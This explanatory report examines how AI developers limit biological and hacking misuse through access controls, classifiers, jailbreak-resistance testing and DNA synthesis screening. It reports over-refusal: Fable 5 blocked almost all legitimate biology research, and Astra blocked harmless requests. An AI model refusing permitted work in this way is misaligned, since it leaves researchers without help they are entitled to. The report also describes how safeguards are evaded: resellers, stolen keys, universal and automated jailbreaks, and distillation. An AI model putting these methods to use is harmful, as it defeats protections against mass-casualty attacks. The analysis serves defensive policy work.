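### Setting a threshold without a clear test

Many developers set capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

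Anthropic no longer waits for proof that a model has crossed the first threshold. It says it can't be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 has done so, so it treats the model as if it had and applies classifiers, access controls and other protections. This makes sense if a false negative would do far more harm than a false positive.

Anthropic uses a different standard for CB-2. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, because the model lacked original ideas and made mistakes that only experts would catch, but it still restricted access to some advanced biology. In June it had called the same decision about Mythos 5 a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". By August it had also updated the definition of the threshold, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so decisions from different dates may not be comparable.

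Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2, but wants Anthropic to explain what score would have changed its mind. Without a trigger set in advance, a developer can keep treating each small improvement as acceptable. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a trial result that would affect policy. If the internet group again succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time, a trial as large as Active Site's would have about an 85 per cent chance of detecting a gain of that size. If a smaller gain would be dangerous, the trial would have to be larger.

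Trials are also too slow to run before every release. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out during it. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. It also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them takes months.

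This schedule works only if the developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result. Suppose a model adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk, as in the influenza scenario, and a trial shows this after six months. If the model is closed and the developer then fixes the problem completely, the mistake adds about half a percentage point of risk. If the model is open-weight, people can keep using their copies, and the added risk continues until a defence makes the model less dangerous or a comparable model would have appeared anyway. An open-weight model therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before release.

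## Restricting who can use an AI model

A developer that suspects its model could help an attacker can limit who uses it. The options range from letting anyone download the model's files to keeping the model inside the company. Stricter limits shut out more attackers but also more honest users.

| Choice | Whom it stops | Whom it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Almost nobody, except people who can neither run the model nor pay someone to run it for them | Anyone else, including people the developer would like to ban |
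| Accounts with identity checks | People who fear that the police could trace them, and banned users who can't get a new identity | People with false or stolen identities, customers of illegal resellers, and attackers with a clean record |
| Regional limits | Casual users in excluded countries | Attackers in permitted countries, and people abroad who hide where they are |
| Programmes for vetted users | Lone novices, and organisations that can't show a legitimate purpose | Scientists who pass the checks and then misuse the model, and people who steal their accounts |
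| No release | Everyone outside the company | Employees, thieves who copy the model's files, and anyone who can use a similar model |

Open release is the only one of these choices that a developer can't undo. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers can monitor users, ban them or withdraw a model only while they control access to it. Anyone with the model's files can also remove its refusal training, often easily.

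A developer can at least postpone an open release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the files of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai wanted to test and strengthen its safeguards first.

Identity checks deter misuse as well as block it, because someone who has given a real name can expect the police to find them. But the checks verify the account holder, who may not be the person using the account. Anthropic describes criminals who used a legitimate customer's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A ban can also come too late. A group in northern Yemen was using Claude to write guidance software for missiles, and by the time Anthropic banned the group, it had built a simulation tool that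 works without Claude.

Regional limits do nothing to stop a plotter who lives in a permitted country. They make more sense against foreign governments and companies, though these are also best able to evade them.

### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 is the best public evidence of how these restrictions work in practice. It describes five cases of possible biological misuse, and the scientists in all five had bypassed the company's regional limits.

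One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this subject on the stronger models, so every exchange was with Claude Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical, and much less than a stronger model would have given. The regional limit failed, but the classifiers still reduced how much help the researcher got, a benefit that a simple count of stopped attempts would miss.

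Anthropic had less success stopping a service that gave dozens of life scientists unauthorised access to AI models. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to the service, banned the accounts it could link to the service and worked with partners to take down the networks behind it. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the service again under new identities.

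The service also used other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude's refusals still helped if those models were worse at biology, but Anthropic doesn't report how good they were at it. Meanwhile, the chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

In the third case, a customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

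The last two researchers studied venoms and toxins, largely without interference. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to judge experts working on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. One of these researchers told Claude to keep its descriptions of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. This is suspicious, but there could be an innocent reason, such as protecting unpublished work.

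All of these people were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm. The five cases may therefore include no attempts of the kind that count toward the annual risk. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses.

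The Nuclear Threat Initiative concludes from the report that the debate "is no longer about whether anyone would try to misuse AI". This is clearly true of hacking and fraud. The biological cases show that scientists will evade access controls to do risky research, but that is weaker evidence that anyone is using AI to plan mass killing.

Anthropic can report only what it detects, so we can't tell from its cases how many people the regional limits turned away or how many others got in undetected. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, none of the misuse Anthropic described involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 had been on sale only since June, and very few customers had access to Mythos.

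Outsiders can't check the biological cases either, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and agents, partly to protect the scientists. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes a social media user who complained that journalists were repeating claims nobody could verify.

### How open-weight models limit the gain

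A restriction helps only to the extent that the restricted model is better than whatever a blocked attacker would use instead. In the earlier example, a model raised an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 5 per cent, so a perfect safeguard removed 80 per cent of the risk. If an open-weight model gives the same attacker a 4 per cent chance, restricting the first model removes only 20 per cent. In general:

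Largest share of risk a restriction can remove = 1 − chance with the best substitute ÷ chance with the restricted model

The best substitute could also be a closed model from a less careful company, as it was for the service in the chikungunya case.

Open-weight models have few effective safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. AISI's testers met little resistance when they asked open-weight models to do hacking tasks.

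These models are also cheaper than Claude. At advertised prices, one long hacking test cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable, but an attacker who lost access to Claude would spend less with either model.

Hackers are already using both of the main ways round access controls. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency largely attributed the lower cost of attacks to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, but AI made them faster and more persistent.

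The NCSC's finding is strong evidence that hackers find substitutes, but weaker evidence that people planning a biological attack would, because some of them may not know where to find an illegal reseller or may fear that the reseller is a police informant.

### The time a restriction buys

Open-weight models eventually match any closed model, so a restriction mainly buys time. Several organisations have estimated how much by finding the older closed model that performs about as well as the best open one:

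| Source | Date | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

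The figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, come from its *Open-weight models* and its capabilities index. Each CAISI gap is the time between the release of GLM-5.2 and the release of the closed model CAISI found comparable, which was GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 for hacking.

Six months is a reasonable single estimate of the gap for late 2026, with a range of four to seven. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months during most of 2025, but Epoch's figure for the overall gap rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. None of these tests covers biology, where the gap could be quite different.

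The delay that a restriction can provide is counted from the restricted model's release. If the developer waits three months before restricting the model, only about three months of delay remain. If a rival company offers an equally good closed model with weaker controls two months after the release, the delay lasts two months.

A group as patient as Aum Shinrikyo, which worked on its weapons for about five years, could wait for the next open-weight model. But if developers restrict every new generation of models, they keep attackers about six months behind.

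In the earlier example, the annual risk starts at zero and climbs by 0.4 percentage points a year. Delaying the climb by six months lowers the ten-year risk from 18.1 to 16.5 per cent and reduces the average number of catastrophes over the ten years by about a tenth.

In computer security, defenders can use the extra months to find and fix flaws with the best closed models. They have to work quickly because GLM-5.3 can already turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users receive the updates. Epoch AI put the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack. The head start therefore helps only people whose software gets fixed in time. In biology, defences such as new vaccines and better air filtration usually take far longer than six months to develop and install, so the same delay may help less.

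Limiting access to a model can also lengthen the gap. Since February 2026, Anthropic has found seven Chinese laboratories secretly collecting large numbers of Claude's answers to train their own models. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when few of the answers concerned those subjects, and it didn't inherit Claude's safeguards. All the campaigns targeted models on general sale, and Anthropic saw no such attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

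### Programmes for vetted users

Anthropic concluded from the five cases that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. It already sells access through such programmes, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the evidence supports part of it. A classifier assesses only the request, which often doesn't reveal the user's purpose. Information about the user and their institution can help clarify it.

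Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks on biology. The newest of these models, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available only to vetted organisations.

One OpenAI programme opens its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to selected companies that do legitimate life-science research and have strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Another, described in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, serves government partners and developers building defences against biological threats. Giving these users a strong model before attackers have anything similar is one of the few ways to use the six-month gap in biology.

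The most detailed public conditions are those in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a form for organisations that want to use its ordinary models for biology. Applicants have to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and describe research that fits their institution's mission. They also have to:

- run background checks on staff where appropriate, and regularly review who has access
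- have a way for staff to report misconduct
- name someone who is responsible for detecting insider threats
- tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access

Vetting should work well against novices, who have no laboratory to vouch for them. It is less certain to stop people like those in Anthropic's cases. The bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution, and both toxin projects had mostly medical aims. A programme that checked only credentials might have admitted them. Excluding everyone from certain countries would have kept them out, but it would also have kept out most of the harmless scientists in the 30-day review.

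Vetting would still reduce risk if a few dangerous insiders passed the checks. Suppose one attacker in twenty could pass. If the restricted model gives an attacker a 5 per cent chance of success and the best substitute gives 4 per cent, vetting removes 19 per cent of the risk, compared with 20 per cent if no attacker could pass. If there is no useful substitute and the chance without AI is 1 per cent, vetting removes 76 per cent instead of 80. A good open-weight substitute therefore reduces the benefit of vetting far more than the insiders do.

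### US limits on model releases in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The controls required Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals, DIGIT reports. According to ERP Today's *life sciences AI* page, the government acted because of cybersecurity concerns and later lifted the controls, though Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

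While the ban was in force, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match Claude Opus 4.8, then one of the leading American models, at carrying out tasks on its own. CAISI, however, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American ones. The ban therefore kept both foreign hackers and foreign defenders from using something better than they could download.

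A ban of less than three weeks can do little good unless someone uses the time to improve the safeguards. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale could help governments decide when a flaw justifies withdrawing a model.

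A June executive order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement. But OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

The framework doesn't cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Nobody can withdraw these models after release, but extending the framework to them would have a limited effect because Chinese companies make the best ones and have no obligation to take part.

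Some biosecurity experts want the government to go further. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks. Independent reviewers could also check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust, such as Anthropic's account of its five cases.

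### Whether the restrictions are worth their burden

Researchers have good reason to complain about these restrictions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. Anthropic loosened them in August but acknowledged that the model was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

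Vetted access solves the problem only for people who can get it. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", but the programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. A small university laboratory may have nobody to put in charge of insider threats, and an independent scientist has no institution. The scientists behind the chikungunya proposal kept working in the meantime.

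Open access can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then protect against millions more. Papadatos, another expert quoted by The Next Web, thinks this is overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

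The case for restriction is mainly that it can hinder less capable attackers. In a survey described by Bettelheim and Owens, 70 per cent of more than 100 national security experts thought AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would be within two to three years. They saw the main danger as AI making such weapons easier for less-skilled people and states to develop. A lone novice is less likely than a state laboratory to have a reseller, a false identity and colleagues who can run an open-weight model. The people who evaded Anthropic's controls were mostly trained scientists with institutional support, so their success is weak evidence of how a novice would fare.

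Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities they could not find anywhere else. That is a strong reason to restrict it, but only until other available models have the same abilities. If open-weight models are as far behind in biology as in other fields, they will match Fable 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. After that, the restriction would still burden researchers but would stop only attackers who didn't know about the alternatives or couldn't use them. Developers should apply their strictest controls to new abilities and loosen them once an equally capable open-weight model is available.

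AI companies also have a reason not to push risky users away too soon. Anthropic learned about the chikungunya project only because someone asked Claude for help with it. If the scientists had used an open-weight model on their own computers from the start, no AI company would have seen the request. Investigators of terrorist financing face the same choice when they decide whether to freeze an account or watch it.

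## Refusal training and classifiers

Besides controlling who can use a model, developers limit what users can get from it. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add classifiers, account bans and fixes to deal with what the refusals miss. All of these safeguards sometimes fail, and people regularly find new jailbreaks. But the safeguards can still prevent an attack if they slow the attacker down so much that he gives up.

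### How the layers work together

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe the safeguards that a careful developer might combine:

| Safeguard | What it does | Why it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Training can't cover every way of asking |
| Input classifier | Blocks harmful requests before the model sees them | A request can look harmless on its own |
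| Output classifier | Reads the request and answer together and blocks harmful answers | It may be less capable than the model and miss what an answer means |
| Account bans | Shut out people who keep making suspicious requests | A banned user may get a new identity |
| Rapid repair | Retrains the model and classifiers on newly found jailbreaks, every 24 hours in this example | It fixes only the jailbreaks that the developer knows about |

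The layers reinforce one another. Someone looking for a jailbreak will usually fail many times first, and the classifiers log each failure. These logs can lead the developer to ban the user, and they also provide examples for the next repair.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a working version of this design. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking and passes them to a slower model, which decides whether to block the answer. In higher-risk uses, another program monitors the answering model's internal activity and can pause the answer for a check. Users who keep triggering these checks may get a stricter version of the model or lose their accounts.

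When the classifiers on Fable 5 detect a hacking request, they pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8, so an honest user whom they flag by mistake still gets some help. Anthropic found that this lowered Fable 5's performance on hacking tests to about the level of Opus 4.8.

OpenAI trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to miss the same requests. This helps catch oddly worded harmful requests, but one that looks exactly like honest research may get past every layer.

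Refusals have become much harder to defeat. OpenAI tested its models, without their classifiers, on prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier models. Astra refused 97.3 per cent of the high-risk biology prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8 per cent. For hacking prompts, the rate rose from 59 to 91.5 per cent. The comparison favours Astra because the prompts targeted older models, but half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training.

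SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its own set of requests. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of those that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also blocked 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent.

Neither refusal rate measures how many attacks the safeguards would stop. OpenAI worries less about a single dangerous answer getting through, because it expects that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems specific to their work. If that's right, the time an attacker needs to get all that help is a better measure of the safeguards than the refusal rate.

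### From testers' hours to the risk of an attack

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could turn that time into an estimate of risk in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. In their hypothetical example, a developer has a model that could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count only efforts that last more than two weeks.

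The first step is to measure how long skilled testers need to get past the safeguards. Experts write harmful requests like those an attacker would make, and the testers try to get them answered. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an unguarded model's answer. Plotting requests answered against time spent gives a curve for each tester.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) used a similar test on a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers. Testers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works for many different harmful requests. They had eight requests to get past the classifiers. They reported their own time spent, so the times are only as reliable as their records.

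The test underestimates the risk if the testers are less skilled or less motivated than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues would therefore hire people with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them for each success, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company. The testers would be allowed to use anything available to a novice, including other AI models and jailbreaks for sale.

Bans need a separate test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. Instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team sets that penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account.

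Next, experts estimate an attacker's chance of success after any given amount of time, first without the model and then with an unguarded one. They base the second estimate partly on tests of what the model can do. The developer then adds the time that testers spent getting past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model makes two useful requests a day and has a 10 per cent chance of success after 60 requests, which take 30 days. If getting those 60 answers past the safeguards takes another 45 days, the attacker reaches the same 10 per cent after 75 days. In general:

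Chance with safeguards after (r ÷ Q + E) days = chance without safeguards after r ÷ Q days

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number the attacker makes per day, and E is the number of days the attacker spends getting all r requests past the safeguards.

The last input is how long novices are willing to keep trying. For each situation, the developer averages the chance of success over novices with different amounts of patience, then calculates:

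Expected damage per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × damage per success

The risk that the guarded model adds is the expected damage with the model minus the expected damage without any model. The developer releases the model only if this difference is below a limit it has already set. It keeps testing after release, and if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

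### When extra time changes the result

Suppose 100 novices start working on an attack. Seventy will give up after one month, 25 after six months and five after 24 months. The number who finish depends on how long the task takes:

| Situation | Months needed | Novices who finish |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 12 | 5 |
| Unguarded model | 4 | 30 |
| Safeguards that add five months | 9 | 5 |
| Safeguards that add one month | 5 | 30 |

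Extra time reduces risk only when it makes the task last beyond the point at which people give up. In this example that point is six months, so the safeguards have to add more than two months to the four the task takes with the model. The weaker safeguards remove none of the risk that the model added, because everyone who would have worked for four months is also willing to work for five. The stronger ones remove all of it, even though everyone can eventually get past them. Adding more than five months would not reduce the risk further, because the five most patient novices could finish without the model anyway.

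Real people would give up at more varied times. If the middle 25 gave up at times spread evenly between two and ten months, about 24 of the 100 would finish with an unguarded model. A one-month delay would reduce that to 21, and a five-month delay to eight. Each extra month would stop about three more people, so even small delays would help a little.

The result depends heavily on a guess about how long people who want to commit mass murder keep trying. If all 25 people in the middle group gave up after ten months instead of six, the safeguards that add five months would stop nobody. Experts can estimate how long people persist, but they have very few cases to learn from.

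### How long it takes to defeat the safeguards

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the clearest public figures on the effort an expert needs to jailbreak a model. It compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The second jailbreak worked about as well as the first.

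UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and the strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into them. Developers had concentrated on biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that UK AISI's jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

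Seven hours is very little compared with the months in the example. Even if a novice needed ten times as long as an expert, one jailbreak would take 70 hours, or less than two weeks of full-time work. That would lengthen the task from four months to about four and a half, and 30 novices would still finish.

But a jailbreak may not keep working. Suppose the developer patches each one soon after the novice starts using it, and the novice needs ten to complete the project. Finding them would take 700 hours, or about four months of full-time work. The whole task would take eight months, and only five novices would finish. Safeguards that an expert can defeat in a day may therefore stop most novices if the developer patches jailbreaks quickly.

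An outside attacker might need more or less time than the experts did. OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers unguarded versions of its models, showed them its safety monitor's reasoning, and switched off some protections. An outsider without that help would probably need longer. But a February 2026 entry in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* announces an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with a program like that might need little skill, although bans could still stop the program if it made many suspicious requests.

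Testers continued to find jailbreaks in 2026, especially for hacking. UK AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, some within hours, according to an account of the system card by Penligent, a security company. OpenAI fixed the ones it learned about, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a common AI chip.

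*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in August, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreaks. It found none in Claude Fable 5 either, but many in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's repairs may explain why the GPT-5.6 Sol result differs from UK AISI's, or UK AISI's testers may have searched better. The search method matters, since in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a search guided by experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as a random one.

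The results for Grok also show that a developer's progress can be uneven across subjects. The expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, it found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

The latest models appear harder to defeat. Four private companies tested Astra before its release in September 2026, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the jailbreak to get forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got help with hacking, which the company then took steps to block. OpenAI still thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. The same month, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

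To use results like these in a safety case, a developer also needs to know how many testers there were and how long they tried. A hundred skilled testers finding nothing in a month is much stronger evidence than two finding nothing in an afternoon.

Developers also offer rewards for jailbreaks. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get GPT-5.5 to answer five forbidden biology questions with a single prompt, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). Clymer and colleagues also suggest buying jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. OpenAI's reward was close to the $30,000 limit they set for a novice's budget, so few novices could have outbid it, though a seller can sell the same jailbreak to many people.

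### When everyone gets the same bypass

The biggest threat to this safety case is that someone finds a universal jailbreak and shares it. That person may not want to hurt anyone, but novices would no longer have to spend time getting past the safeguards. In the example, the number who finish would rise from five to 30 if the jailbreak kept working.

Clymer and colleagues reply that the developer would have time to respond, because attackers would still have months of other work to do. They simulated novices who start at different times, then made the safeguards fail completely on a chosen day. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the limit. A developer that responds within one month could therefore repair the safeguards or restrict access before then.

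The same reasoning applies to the 100 novices. A novice completes a ninth of the task each month with the safeguards that add five months, and a quarter each month with a working jailbreak. A novice who gives up after six months will finish only if the jailbreak works for at least 2.4 of those months. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after one month, that novice will have done 81 per cent of the task before giving up.

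But three jailbreaks that each work for one month in the same half-year would together give the person enough time to finish. A developer should therefore track the total time during which at least one shared jailbreak works against its safeguards, even if it repairs each one promptly.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that a shared jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try. But people who had given up could hear about it and start again, and the risk would then pass the limit sooner than in the simulation.

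Anthropic had to make a repair of this kind in June 2026, when export controls forced it to withdraw Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the controls were a response to a jailbreak technique. The model returned 19 days later with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. This was within the one month Clymer and colleagues allow, though the government had forced the withdrawal. The 99 per cent figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against a new one.

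Fixing a jailbreak quickly can force attackers to spend time finding another, but only if the developer knows about the first. Developers can find a published jailbreak fairly easily, but someone who keeps one secret may be able to use it for months. The classifiers may not flag it, because a jailbreak that works has already got past them.

Repair also comes too late if the attacker can get all the necessary help at once. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice benefits from only a few answers a day and spends the rest of the time on other work. This is plausible in a laboratory, where people often don't know what to ask until an experiment fails, but less so in hacking, where a few answers might be enough to produce a working attack. Clymer and colleagues accept that their method is hard to justify when a few requests could cause great harm, and leave very fast attacks to future research.

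Fast repair is also no help with open-weight models, which developers can't fix after release.

### What the safety case leaves out

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally more useful than having no model. A developer can allow for the uncertainty by choosing cautious inputs, but they warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

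Their safety case also covers only novices. It assumes that the AI model can't raise the risk above the limit by helping anyone else. That would be a poor assumption for the strongest models of 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable's safeguards make it suitable for general release. In June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with plenty of resources. Such attackers can hire people to look for jailbreaks and keep going for years, as Aum Shinrikyo did, so a delay of a few months might not stop them.

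The calculation assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and that AI helps only by saving time. If a model leads more people to try, or enables people to succeed who otherwise never would, the true risk could be higher than the estimate.

The calculation could also understate what the safeguards achieve. It counts a ban only as lost time, but a developer may also report the worst cases to the police. Someone willing to spend a year on an attack may still give up if each failed jailbreak could lead to an arrest.

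These uncertainties matter less when a developer is choosing between two safeguards. A safeguard that delays novices by five months will stop at least as many of them as one that delays them by one month, however patient they are. The developer needs a good estimate of their patience only to decide whether the extra four months outweigh the stronger safeguard's drawbacks, or to show that the remaining risk is below the developer's limit.

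## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Developers can't enforce their safeguards on an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. But any model, open or closed, can give only advice, and someone who wants to release a pathogen still has to turn that advice into living material, which usually means buying something. Synthesis screening adds a control at the point of purchase by having companies that make DNA to order check the order and the customer's identity before shipping.

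### Why DNA is a good place for a control

DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, and suppliers can build it in whatever sequence a customer specifies. Scientists use this service to develop vaccines and gene therapies, but it could also help someone make a virus. In 2002 microbiologists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA for $300,000. The same material would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity projects.

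Sentinel Bio and its research partners assessed more than 200 other possible points of control, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, and an order for it reveals far more about the buyer's purpose than an order for pipettes does. Gene-length DNA is also hard to make well, so only about 200 companies sell it, roughly 70 per cent of them in the United States, China and the European Union. Drug enforcement benefited from a similar concentration in the supply of ephedrine, which a few large suppliers sold to many illegal laboratories.

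Sentinel Bio funds work on screening, so it has a stake in this conclusion. But *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) also describes synthesis as the key point for stopping misuse.

### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier's software compares the order with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It checks the order piece by piece so that it flags a dangerous stretch even inside a longer harmless one. Under the US framework of 2024, each piece was 200 nucleotides long, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Suppliers could exempt listed sequences that pose no known risk.

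Some flagged orders are legitimate, since people who develop vaccines also need DNA from pathogens. The supplier therefore looks at the customer's publications, employer and any sanctions before deciding whether to ship. If it still has doubts, it can refuse the order and report the customer. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarises US health department guidance, which recommends checking every recipient of flagged DNA and keeping a record of each transfer. These records could help investigators trace an attack to the buyer, which may deter someone who expects to pass the checks.

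Checking customers costs more than checking sequences, which free software can do. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while a reviewer assisted by AI cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so using AI would cut the cost of checking a new customer from 7 to 20 per cent of the order to less than 2 per cent.

Suppliers have also disagreed about what to flag. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) found that companies drew up their lists independently, so one might refuse an order that another would accept. A consortium of suppliers, software developers and scientists has since classified more than 1.1 million sequences to provide a basis for a common standard.

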